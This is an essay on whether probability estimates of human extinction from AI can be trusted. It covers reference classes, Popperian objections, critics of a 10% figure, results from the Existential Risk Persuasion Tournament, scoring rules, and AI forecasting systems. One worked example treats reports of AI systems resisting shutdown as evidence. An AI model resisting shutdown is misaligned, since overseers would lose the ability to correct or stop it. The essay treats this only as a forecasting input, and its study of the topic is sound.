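Induction needs a reference class. A car insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it picks. A reference class is harder to choose for political events. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a country leaving an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, but think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was. Forecasters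 have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

Deducing a probability requires a reliable theory. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need. Most of them assume it would need about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption tenuous, and even if it were right, it would have no bearing on the chance of losing control of AI.

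That leaves judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs past cases or a theory, and only avoids having to show them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. A good record on other questions would not help either, in part because ordinary scoring could hardly detect someone who overestimates very rare disasters.

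### Asteroids

Narayanan and Kapoor think scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though this, like extinction from AI, has never happened. So they accept that an event can have a probability without having happened before.

Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Suppose, in round numbers, that impacts with the energy of a thousand tons of TNT happen four times a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. An impact 100 million times as energetic would then be 8⁸ (about 17 million) times rarer, happening about once every four million years. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

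The estimate depends on the physics as much as the counting. If each tenfold increase made impacts six times rarer instead of eight, the large impact would happen ten times as often. Extrapolating without physics can go wrong, as a calculation by titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows. Researchers had listed over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years and found that the death tolls followed the same kind of pattern. Extending that pattern to a death toll of the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years.

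titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The pattern held over three powers of ten, and the calculation extends it over another seven. The slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during those 50 years, and over seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. There were plenty of frequencies here, and they still couldn't produce a credible probability of extinction. The same exercise for deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low figure, but it would describe today's systems, when the worry is about future ones.

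Even the asteroid estimate leaves out whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that this omission is useful for asteroids, because it shows what would happen if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline. It would not exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

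### Three reference classes and five answers

Someone might reply that several reference classes fit AI a little, even if none fits it well. Three candidates are humanity's record of survival, earlier technologies that people feared would be catastrophic, and species that lost out to more capable ones. Laplace's rule, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), gives a probability estimate from each record. The list of 20 feared technologies is invented for illustration, and the other counts are approximate.

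| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries that modern humans have existed | 0 extinctions in 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Mammal species since 1500 | roughly 90 extinctions in 6,000 | 1.5% |
| Technologies feared as catastrophic | 0 extinctions in 20 | 4.5% |
| Other kinds of human and the other great apes, over the past 100,000 years | 4 extinctions in 11 | 38% |
| Other kinds of human alone, over the past 100,000 years | 4 extinctions in 4 | 83% |

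The highest estimate is 2,500 times the lowest, and each row is open to objection. Almost none of the 3,000 centuries had computers. If we count only the four years since chatbots became popular in late 2022, an extension of Laplace's rule gives humanity a 5 in 105 chance of surviving the next hundred years, which is absurd. Four years of data barely affect the rule's starting assumption that every yearly extinction rate is equally likely.

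The estimate from feared technologies depends on how many technologies are listed. With 100, it falls from 4.5% to about 1%. Nuclear weapons surely belong on the list, but the world has lived with them for only about 80 years, so it may be too early to count them as safe.

The last two rows both come from the idea that a more capable species tends to displace its relatives. Neanderthals and at least three other kinds of human died out after modern humans appeared, though researchers still dispute how much modern humans contributed. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have survived, mostly in small numbers. Including these apes more than halves the estimate. None of these species could design its competitor or test it first, as AI companies can.

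Averaging the classes still requires judgement. Suppose someone treats each figure as a chance for this century and gives 80% of the weight to the survival record, 15% to feared technologies and 5% to other kinds of human. The weighted average is 4.9%. If they cut the last weight to 1% and move the difference to feared technologies, the average falls to 1.7%. Most of the 4.9% comes from the weight on other kinds of human. That weight reflects how strongly the person believes that advanced AI would resemble a rival species, which can't be determined by counting past cases.

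### Unreliable numbers and legitimate policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make two independent claims. They say that estimates of extinction risk are unreliable. They also say that a state may not use such estimates to justify restricting people, because it should not limit freedom based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would burden people and companies who benefit from those models.

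A forecasting system with an excellent record and no explanations might be reliable, but a government that followed it could not explain its decisions to the people it restricted. Conversely, governments have often gone to war on unreliable estimates, and many people think some of those decisions were legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics or companies forecasting extinction. They largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and say their objection is empirical, so better evidence could in principle overcome it.

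Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies that treat extinction risk as urgent, and they think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman asked by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, and Hickman asked what range. These questions are fair because an adviser who says a policy will probably make things worse is making a forecast.

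Hickman also argued that stating numbers helps people see why they disagree. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and a cyberattack using AI then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance can multiply an estimate by at most 100, so one in a million could rise only to one in 10,000. But this mistake supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the two people had said "negligible" and "serious".

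Hickman's real-world example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in December 2021, 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while well-known publications were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone following the forecasts could see the danger growing. But the invasion settled the question within three months, and forecasters had satellite pictures of troops to go on, so the example is good evidence for forecasting wars but much weaker evidence for forecasting extinction.

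The estimates do seem unreliable in the sense that nobody should trust any particular figure. When informed people differ by a factor of 100, most of them must be far from any one correct answer. Large changes of mind are harder to interpret. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Moving between the midpoints of those ranges requires evidence about 12 times as probable if humanity survives as if it doesn't.

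Even a careful estimate can fall from 45% to 6.5%. Someone at 45% can consistently expect up to a 59% chance of later dropping to 6.5%, if they would otherwise become certain of doom. But an outsider can't tell whether Dalrymple learned something strong enough to justify the drop or never had a firm basis for 45%.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to defend as it stands. Reasonable people can reject both the belief that AI will kill everyone and the belief that it is safe to build. If the state may not restrict developers on the basis of a disputed belief, it is not obvious why developers may impose a risk on everyone else on the basis of another disputed belief. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a respectable position in political philosophy. But it is not a finding about probability, so someone who accepts everything they say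 about unreliable numbers can still put the burden on the developers.

### Theories without probabilities

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, hosts of the podcast *Increments*, reject p(doom) for a different reason. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, and they argued about p(doom) with a Bayesian host in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Popper held that scientists guess at explanations and then try to refute them. In his view, a theory that survives is worth keeping for now, but its survival does not make it probable.

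Popperians give probabilities for dice or rainfall but refuse to give them for theories. "Advanced AI will escape human control" is a theory about how certain machines would behave. More data would satisfy someone who wants frequencies behind a number, but a Popperian would use it to try to refute the theory.

Popper argued that good theories are improbable. "The rocket will fail because cold has stiffened its seals" is less probable than "the rocket will fail", since it claims more, but it is much more useful to an engineer, who can test it. Scientists who wanted high probabilities would claim as little as possible. Bayesians can accept this argument, because they want accurate probabilities rather than high ones. The person who decides whether to launch also needs to know the chance of failure from any cause.

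Masrani has also written what the programme's notes call a disproof of probabilistic induction. Popper and the philosopher David Miller published the best-known argument of this kind in 1983. They split a hypothesis H into two parts that are together equivalent to it, "H or E" and "H or not E", where E is the evidence. E makes the first part certain, so they took the second as the part that goes beyond the evidence. They proved that E can never make the second part more probable.

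We can check this with the engineer from earlier, who started at 20% for extinction by AI (H) and then read about systems that resisted shutdown (E). Suppose E had a 50% chance if AI will cause extinction and a 10% chance if it won't. Learning E then raises the probability of H from 20% to 56%, but lowers the probability of "H or not E" from 92% to 56%. Popper and Miller concluded that E counts against everything in H that goes beyond E, and that H becomes more probable only because part of it follows from E.

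The mathematics is correct, but Bayesians usually answer that "H or not E" is a strange choice for the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. That answer seems right here. The statement started at 92% mainly because the engineer didn't expect the result, so "not E" was probably true. Once the result came in, "not E" was false, and only H could make the statement true. The engineer wants to know whether AI will kill everyone, and the probability of that has nearly tripled.

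Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge bears more directly on AI. Nobody can predict a future discovery in detail, because that would mean making it now, and the effects of AI depend on discoveries in both AI and safety. A Bayesian can reply that people often predict that someone will solve a problem even when they don't know the solution themselves. Still, Popper's argument is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of the 2040s, whether they end in disaster or prosperity.

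Popperians also have a useful test for stories of doom, which is whether the explanation is "hard to vary". The physicist David Deutsch uses this phrase for explanations whose details nobody can change without spoiling them. If a critic shows that a bioweapon would not kill everyone and the storyteller simply replaces it with nanotechnology, the story's conclusion never depended on those details. People who expect doom often reply that anyone can predict losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. That prediction is justified by the champion's record of beating thousands of people, and there is no comparable record for AI doom.

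### The critics of autumn 2026

Most of the people who attacked Hubinger's 10% in September and October 2026 agreed that it had no basis, but they disagreed about what it should have been based on.

Shendruk wants probabilities to be based on measurements, which is very close to the frequency view. Rain forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a hundred years of aviation. Extinction by AI has no baseline, so Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many experts' estimates turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

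Gold wants expertise as well as evidence. Like Cosmos Institute, Gold contrasts extinction forecasts with Covid epidemiology, and adds that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and works in a narrow field. Gold grants that Bayesian probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but objects to announcing one to a public that will take it for an expert finding. So Gold might not mind colleagues sharing the same number privately.

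Cantrill (2026) argues in *The contagion of fear* that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which should come from people who know the relevant fields. Coxon had mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without being an expert on either. A biologist's detailed account of how a pathogen could kill everyone would partly meet this standard, even if it contained no frequencies.

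Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used a formula from risk analysis in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure, all future human life, is clear enough, but the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall thinks is far too vague. A specific system with specific powers would be a better starting point, even if no one had seen it fail.

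Harford asked whether anyone could score the forecast and whether it would help with a decision. A forecast can be accurate and still not help with a decision. Planners at a mainframe computer company once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

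In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. Ball considers this, rather than any dispute about probabilities, the real counter-argument, so a better estimate would not answer it.

The label "frequentist" therefore fits only Shendruk well. Several of the others seem to want a convincing account of how the disaster would happen. Carlsmith tried to provide one with his six steps, and the critics could dispute it without first agreeing with him on what a probability is.

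### From "unproven" to "unlikely"

"Nobody has shown that the risk is 10%" and "the risk is far below 10%" are different claims. The second is itself an estimate, so anyone who rejects 10% for lack of data should also ask what data support a lower figure.

Some critics who offer no probability still take the risk seriously. Gold, for example, calls the risks of AI serious and asks people to explain how things could go wrong. Others judge the risk to be low from the start. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told people not to worry about extinction by 2030. Hubinger's figure covered a decade, so both could be right. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most doom scenarios "preposterous", which amounts to judging them very unlikely.

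Pinker has apparently made both kinds of objection. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes him as dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports those odds as between one in five and one in three. If numbers like these only express moods, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the true figure is close to zero without separate reasons. Pinker offers some, including that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

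In reply, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, applied the track-record view to Pinker himself. Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more capable, and each time it did. This record is a good reason to discount his doubts about what AI will be able to do, but it is weaker evidence on whether people could control a very capable system.

Cantrill argues in one essay both that extinction is unlikely and that nobody has shown otherwise. Cantrill points out that computers act in the physical world only through machines that people build and control, and tells readers that their "incredulity is warranted". This is a reasonable argument for a low probability. Cantrill then demands extraordinary evidence, but calling the claim extraordinary already assumes a low prior. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about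 1,100 to reach 10%, while someone who starts at 5% needs a ratio of only about two.

Shendruk slides from "unproven" to "unlikely" by noting that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Shendruk has just said that AI extinction has no baseline, but here uses failed prophecies as a reference class for it. The class is also poor, because nobody would be left to record a prophecy of extinction that came true.

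Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful, but they lean the same way. They list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and mention the reasons for underestimating it only in a footnote, where they call those reasons less persuasive. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, they said it was about a thousand times too high for that label. That implies a threshold for optimism near 1 in 7,000, which is not the same as an estimate of the risk.

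Their later essay, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes what they see as the median outcome without trying to quantify probabilities. That outcome could be ordinary even if the chance of catastrophe were 10% or 40%. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reported that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's figure when it made news. They published an essay on how to limit the damage if alignment fails, which rejected both the fatalism of AI safety researchers and the dismissiveness of cybersecurity experts.

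A lack of evidence can be a fair reason to lower an estimate if we would expect to have the evidence by now. Suppose the chance that someone would already have a tested model predicting extinction from AI is 30% if AI will cause extinction and 5% if it won't. Nobody has such a model, so the likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, which would lower Hubinger's estimate from 10% to 7.6%. A critic would need an argument about AI to justify going from 7.6% to "preposterous".

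## Can a track record show whose AI risk estimate to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody should base policy on estimates of extinction risk. But they added in 2024 that anyone who gave such estimates weight should prefer those from superforecasters to those from AI experts, because trained forecasters had outperformed specialists in earlier research. A year later, enough questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had resolved for its organisers to check whether the superforecasters had been more accurate than the experts.

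### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT with 169 superforecasters and specialists, who answered questions about the next few years as well as about human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

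| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

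Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. How much this should raise confidence in the specialists depends on whether the four outcomes count as separate surprises or as one. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and all four together would be about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the same fast progress in language models probably caused all four. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only 24.6 ÷ 9.7, or about 2.5.

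The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. So the AI specialists may have understood their subject better, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for green technology.

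Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse. However, the typical superforecaster or specialist did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

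This gives some support to the frequency view, since a formula that used only past data did better than individual judgement. But such a formula can't estimate extinction risk, because there is no trend in human extinctions to extend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. But this was a weak test. Suppose better forecasters do give lower extinction estimates, with a correlation of −0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. The measured correlation would then be about −0.15, which is roughly the smallest that could be distinguished from zero with 169 people.

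Sceptics therefore can't say that the low estimates come from the better forecasters. People worried about AI can say that superforecasters underestimated how fast it would improve, but they can't conclude that the superforecasters were equally wrong about extinction. A superforecaster might have given very powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 0.8% chance of causing extinction if it arrived, for a total of 0.4%. Becoming certain that such AI will arrive only doubles the total to 0.8%, still well below the 3% that the median AI expert gave in the XPT. The rest of the gap comes from beliefs about what happens after it arrives, which no benchmark has tested.

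More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has, the specialists will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the specialists did (99% against 91%). For a group that gives low probabilities, one miss can therefore outweigh many correct forecasts.

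### Would a longer record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record of realistic length could show whose estimate to trust. They imagine one forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. The first has the better record, but may have earned it on everyday questions while greatly overestimating the probability of every rare disaster. They say no scoring rule penalizes this mistake enough for anyone to notice.

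Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the exact probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They estimate that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score under the logarithmic rule, and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

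These figures are so large because F and G forecast different events, so most of the gap between their average scores comes from luck on ordinary questions, where they are equally good. If they forecast the same events, their scores on every question with a true probability above 1% would be identical and cancel out.

F has a 95% chance of finishing ahead when its average advantage per question, A, is 1.645 times the standard error of that average. This requires 2.7 × V ÷ A² questions, where V is the variance of the difference between the two scores. With a floor of 1%, A is 0.01² ÷ 4 under the logarithmic score and 0.01³ ÷ 3 under the Brier score.

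| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question (A) | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance if they answer different questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| **Different questions needed** | **about 2 billion each** | **about 2 trillion each** |
| Variance if they answer the same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0000000034 |
| **Same questions needed** | **about 110,000** | **about 80,000** |

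The table also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score, a hundred million, is too low for their own set-up by a factor of about 20. Their footnote calculates this figure as 1 ÷ 0.01⁴, which leaves out the constants. The footnote also puts the variance of each forecaster's scores at about 0.1 under both rules, but it is 0.25 under the logarithmic score and 0.04 under the Brier score. Their figure of a trillion for the Brier score is about right.

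An organiser wouldn't need to ask all 100,000 questions. Only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1% help distinguish F from G, so the organiser could ask just those. G would expect about ten of these events to happen, but only about five would. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation with so few events, but the answer is roughly right.

Larger errors in probability estimates can be detected with fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and 1% is right, there is about a 5% chance that none of them will happen. So if the true chances are one in a million, a few hundred questions will be enough to cast doubt on the 1% estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call systematic overestimates of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". But confirming the one-in-a-million figure would be far harder,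 because 300 questions without an event are about as likely at one in 10,000 as at one in a million.

Their practical conclusion still mostly holds. Nobody has a list of 300 independent events that resemble extinction by AI. They point out that an excellent record on elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster about an alien landing. A long record on rare floods or bank failures could show that someone is careful with small probabilities in general, but not that they understand AI.

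A record of forecasting AI itself is a closer test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to keep doing so, provided the milestone is clearly defined. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, with intelligence defined as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number because of this definition, which they thought so weak that the answer mattered little for policy.

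### Should an uncertain forecaster aim high?

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a rational forecaster who is unsure which of several figures to report should choose one from the high end, which would inflate estimates of AI risk.

This does not follow. Take a forecaster who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% and 10% confident that it is 10%. Averaging the two gives a 1.09% chance of disaster. These are the logarithmic penalties the forecaster should expect from three possible answers, where lower is better:

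| Answer | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, the median | 0.076 |
| 1.09%, the mean | 0.060 |
| 10%, the high end | 0.129 |

Under any proper scoring rule, the mean is the best answer and the high end is the worst. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say in a footnote that such rules reward the mean. They make a better point in the same footnote, that people may think of the median as their true belief. In this example the mean is 11 times the median, so two people with identical beliefs could publish very different numbers if one reports the mean and the other the median. But reporting the mean isn't exaggeration, because it is the forecaster's actual probability of the disaster.

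### Scoring forecasters against each other

The XPT's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts about that year, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting what other forecasters will say. For example, two groups working on the same question might each try to predict the other's median answer.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's answer can encourage honest work. If I expect the other group to study the evidence carefully and get close to the truth, my best guess at their answer is my own best guess at the truth. The method's developers tested it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result, but they note that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the right answer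 and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say.

Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction. If every group starts out believing the risk is 0.4% when it is really 5%, everyone who answers 0.4% gets full marks. A member who finds a strong new argument for 5% would expect to score worse by reporting that number, unless the other group is likely to find the argument too. The XPT's medians are also now public, so future participants could save effort by starting from them and changing little. Estimates might then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

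Reciprocal scoring is therefore most useful for questions that people could answer by working harder. It can show that a group understands its own consensus, but an outsider still needs some other reason to think the consensus is right.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan* (2007), doubts that forecasting tournaments measure what matters. He argues that a few extreme events cause most of the damage in finance and history, and that yes-or-no questions don't show how extreme those events are.

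A forecaster might rightly give a 10% chance that a new disease will kill more than a million people. If it would kill two million whenever it passed that mark, the expected death toll is 200,000. If it would instead kill a billion in one out of ten of those cases, the expected toll is about ten million. The forecaster gets the same score either way, although the expected toll is about 50 times higher in the second case.

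Extinction is a yes-or-no event, so this part of the objection has little force against p(doom). Taleb's broader complaint, which has more force, is that a record built on ordinary events, where extremes are rare or absent, may provide very little evidence of someone's ability to judge an extreme one.

Tetlock has accepted some of this. In 2013, he and Taleb wrote a paper on the difference between predicting whether an event will happen and being exposed to its consequences. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner agreed with Taleb that nobody had shown they could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. But they thought very few events are complete surprises. People had worried about hijackers crashing an airliner into a landmark well before September 2001. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Tetlock also argues that even the collapse of the Soviet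 Union and the Arab Spring belong to reference classes that forecasters can use.

Taleb would rather make societies robust to shocks than try to predict them. Tetlock answers that nobody can prepare for everything, so someone has to judge which shocks are likely enough to prepare for. That seems right, and organisers can partly address Taleb's complaint by asking about several death tolls instead of one. Pandemics and wars come in many sizes, so forecasters can practise on the smaller ones. It is much less clear what a small version of extinction by AI would be, or whether predicting an AI system's misbehaviour in a test counts as practice.

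### AI forecasters

People tire of answering forecasting questions, which limits how long a track record they can build. AI systems can answer thousands of them, and in 2026 they became about as accurate as the best humans over short periods.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures AI systems' progress at forecasting with ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters. Half the questions, such as whether a share price or a count of violent incidents will rise, come from databases. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model they had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose results on the benchmark were statistically indistinguishable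 from the superforecasters'.

Many other early claims of parity relied on questions whose answers were already known, which let researchers test a system without waiting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, such tests are error-prone because information about the answers often leaks into them. ForecastBench avoids this by asking about events that have not happened yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that a system from Cassi AI performed about as well as the superforecasters, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On the market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.41,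 so a gap this large could easily be chance if the two were equally accurate. A small sample can also fail to reveal a real difference, so the test doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison a week later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters had answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, working largely alone and rarely updating their answers. The AI systems were answering different questions two years later. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for how hard the questions were, and it had itself warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

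Good Judgment also suspected that the AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench had given models the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), examined this using 423,396 forecasts. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 would have done significantly better by submitting the price unchanged. None significantly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

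This shows how much of a good score can come from information that somebody else has already put together. It does not show that AI systems cheat or that humans are better, because the superforecasters had seen the prices too. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

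More recent results from Metaculus avoid the two-year gap, because its professional forecasters and the AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead is far too small to rule out chance, though four of the professionals did better than every individual bot.

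In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) considers AI close to top forecasters on social and political questions, though a year earlier he thought it could not compete with them. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI makes up for weaker judgement by doing in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. One of the company's systems, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question.

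None of these tests covers what happens to humanity by 2100. AI systems also share the superforecasters' weakness at predicting AI progress, which Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. One example he gives is the 5% chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year.

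Alexander has found it hard to follow his own advice about trusting good forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes asking two AI systems how likely the United States and China are to agree to slow AI development and verify it by monitoring data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. People in his movement are putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty. He decided the question was probably too unusual for the systems to answer well, though he admits it looks bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenge his views. His reason is still fair, but a critic of AI risk could use it just as well to dismiss a high forecast of extinction.

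### AI estimates of AI risk

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe. Each week the models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short reasons (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The initial four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute publishes the median of the models' answers.

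The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. At launch, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the medians were:

| Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% |

If we read these estimates as one forecast, they imply an average risk of about 0.29% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half that afterwards. The four models' answers to the 2050 question ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Human experts on the institute's panel had given 2% a few months earlier.

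The institute offers parity on ForecastBench as one reason to take AIRO seriously. That is some reason to trust its forecasts for the next few months, but waiting will hardly test its longer-range ones. AIRO gives a 0.47% chance of such a catastrophe by the end of 2030. If none happens, that outcome will have been only 1.005 times as likely under a forecast of 0.01%. AIRO also forecasts smaller harms from AI, including cyberattacks and epidemics, over periods as short as six months, and those forecasts could give it a relevant track record much sooner.

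AIRO also shows how the models' estimates depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Policymakers need conditional forecasts of this kind more than they need a single total. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them, about a year before Alexander wrote about such questions in November. The institute is now running experiments in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

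Models have no market price for extinction to copy, but many surveys have been published. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a well-known survey of AI researchers: what is the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? The models had no web access, and Kauk asked each one five times.

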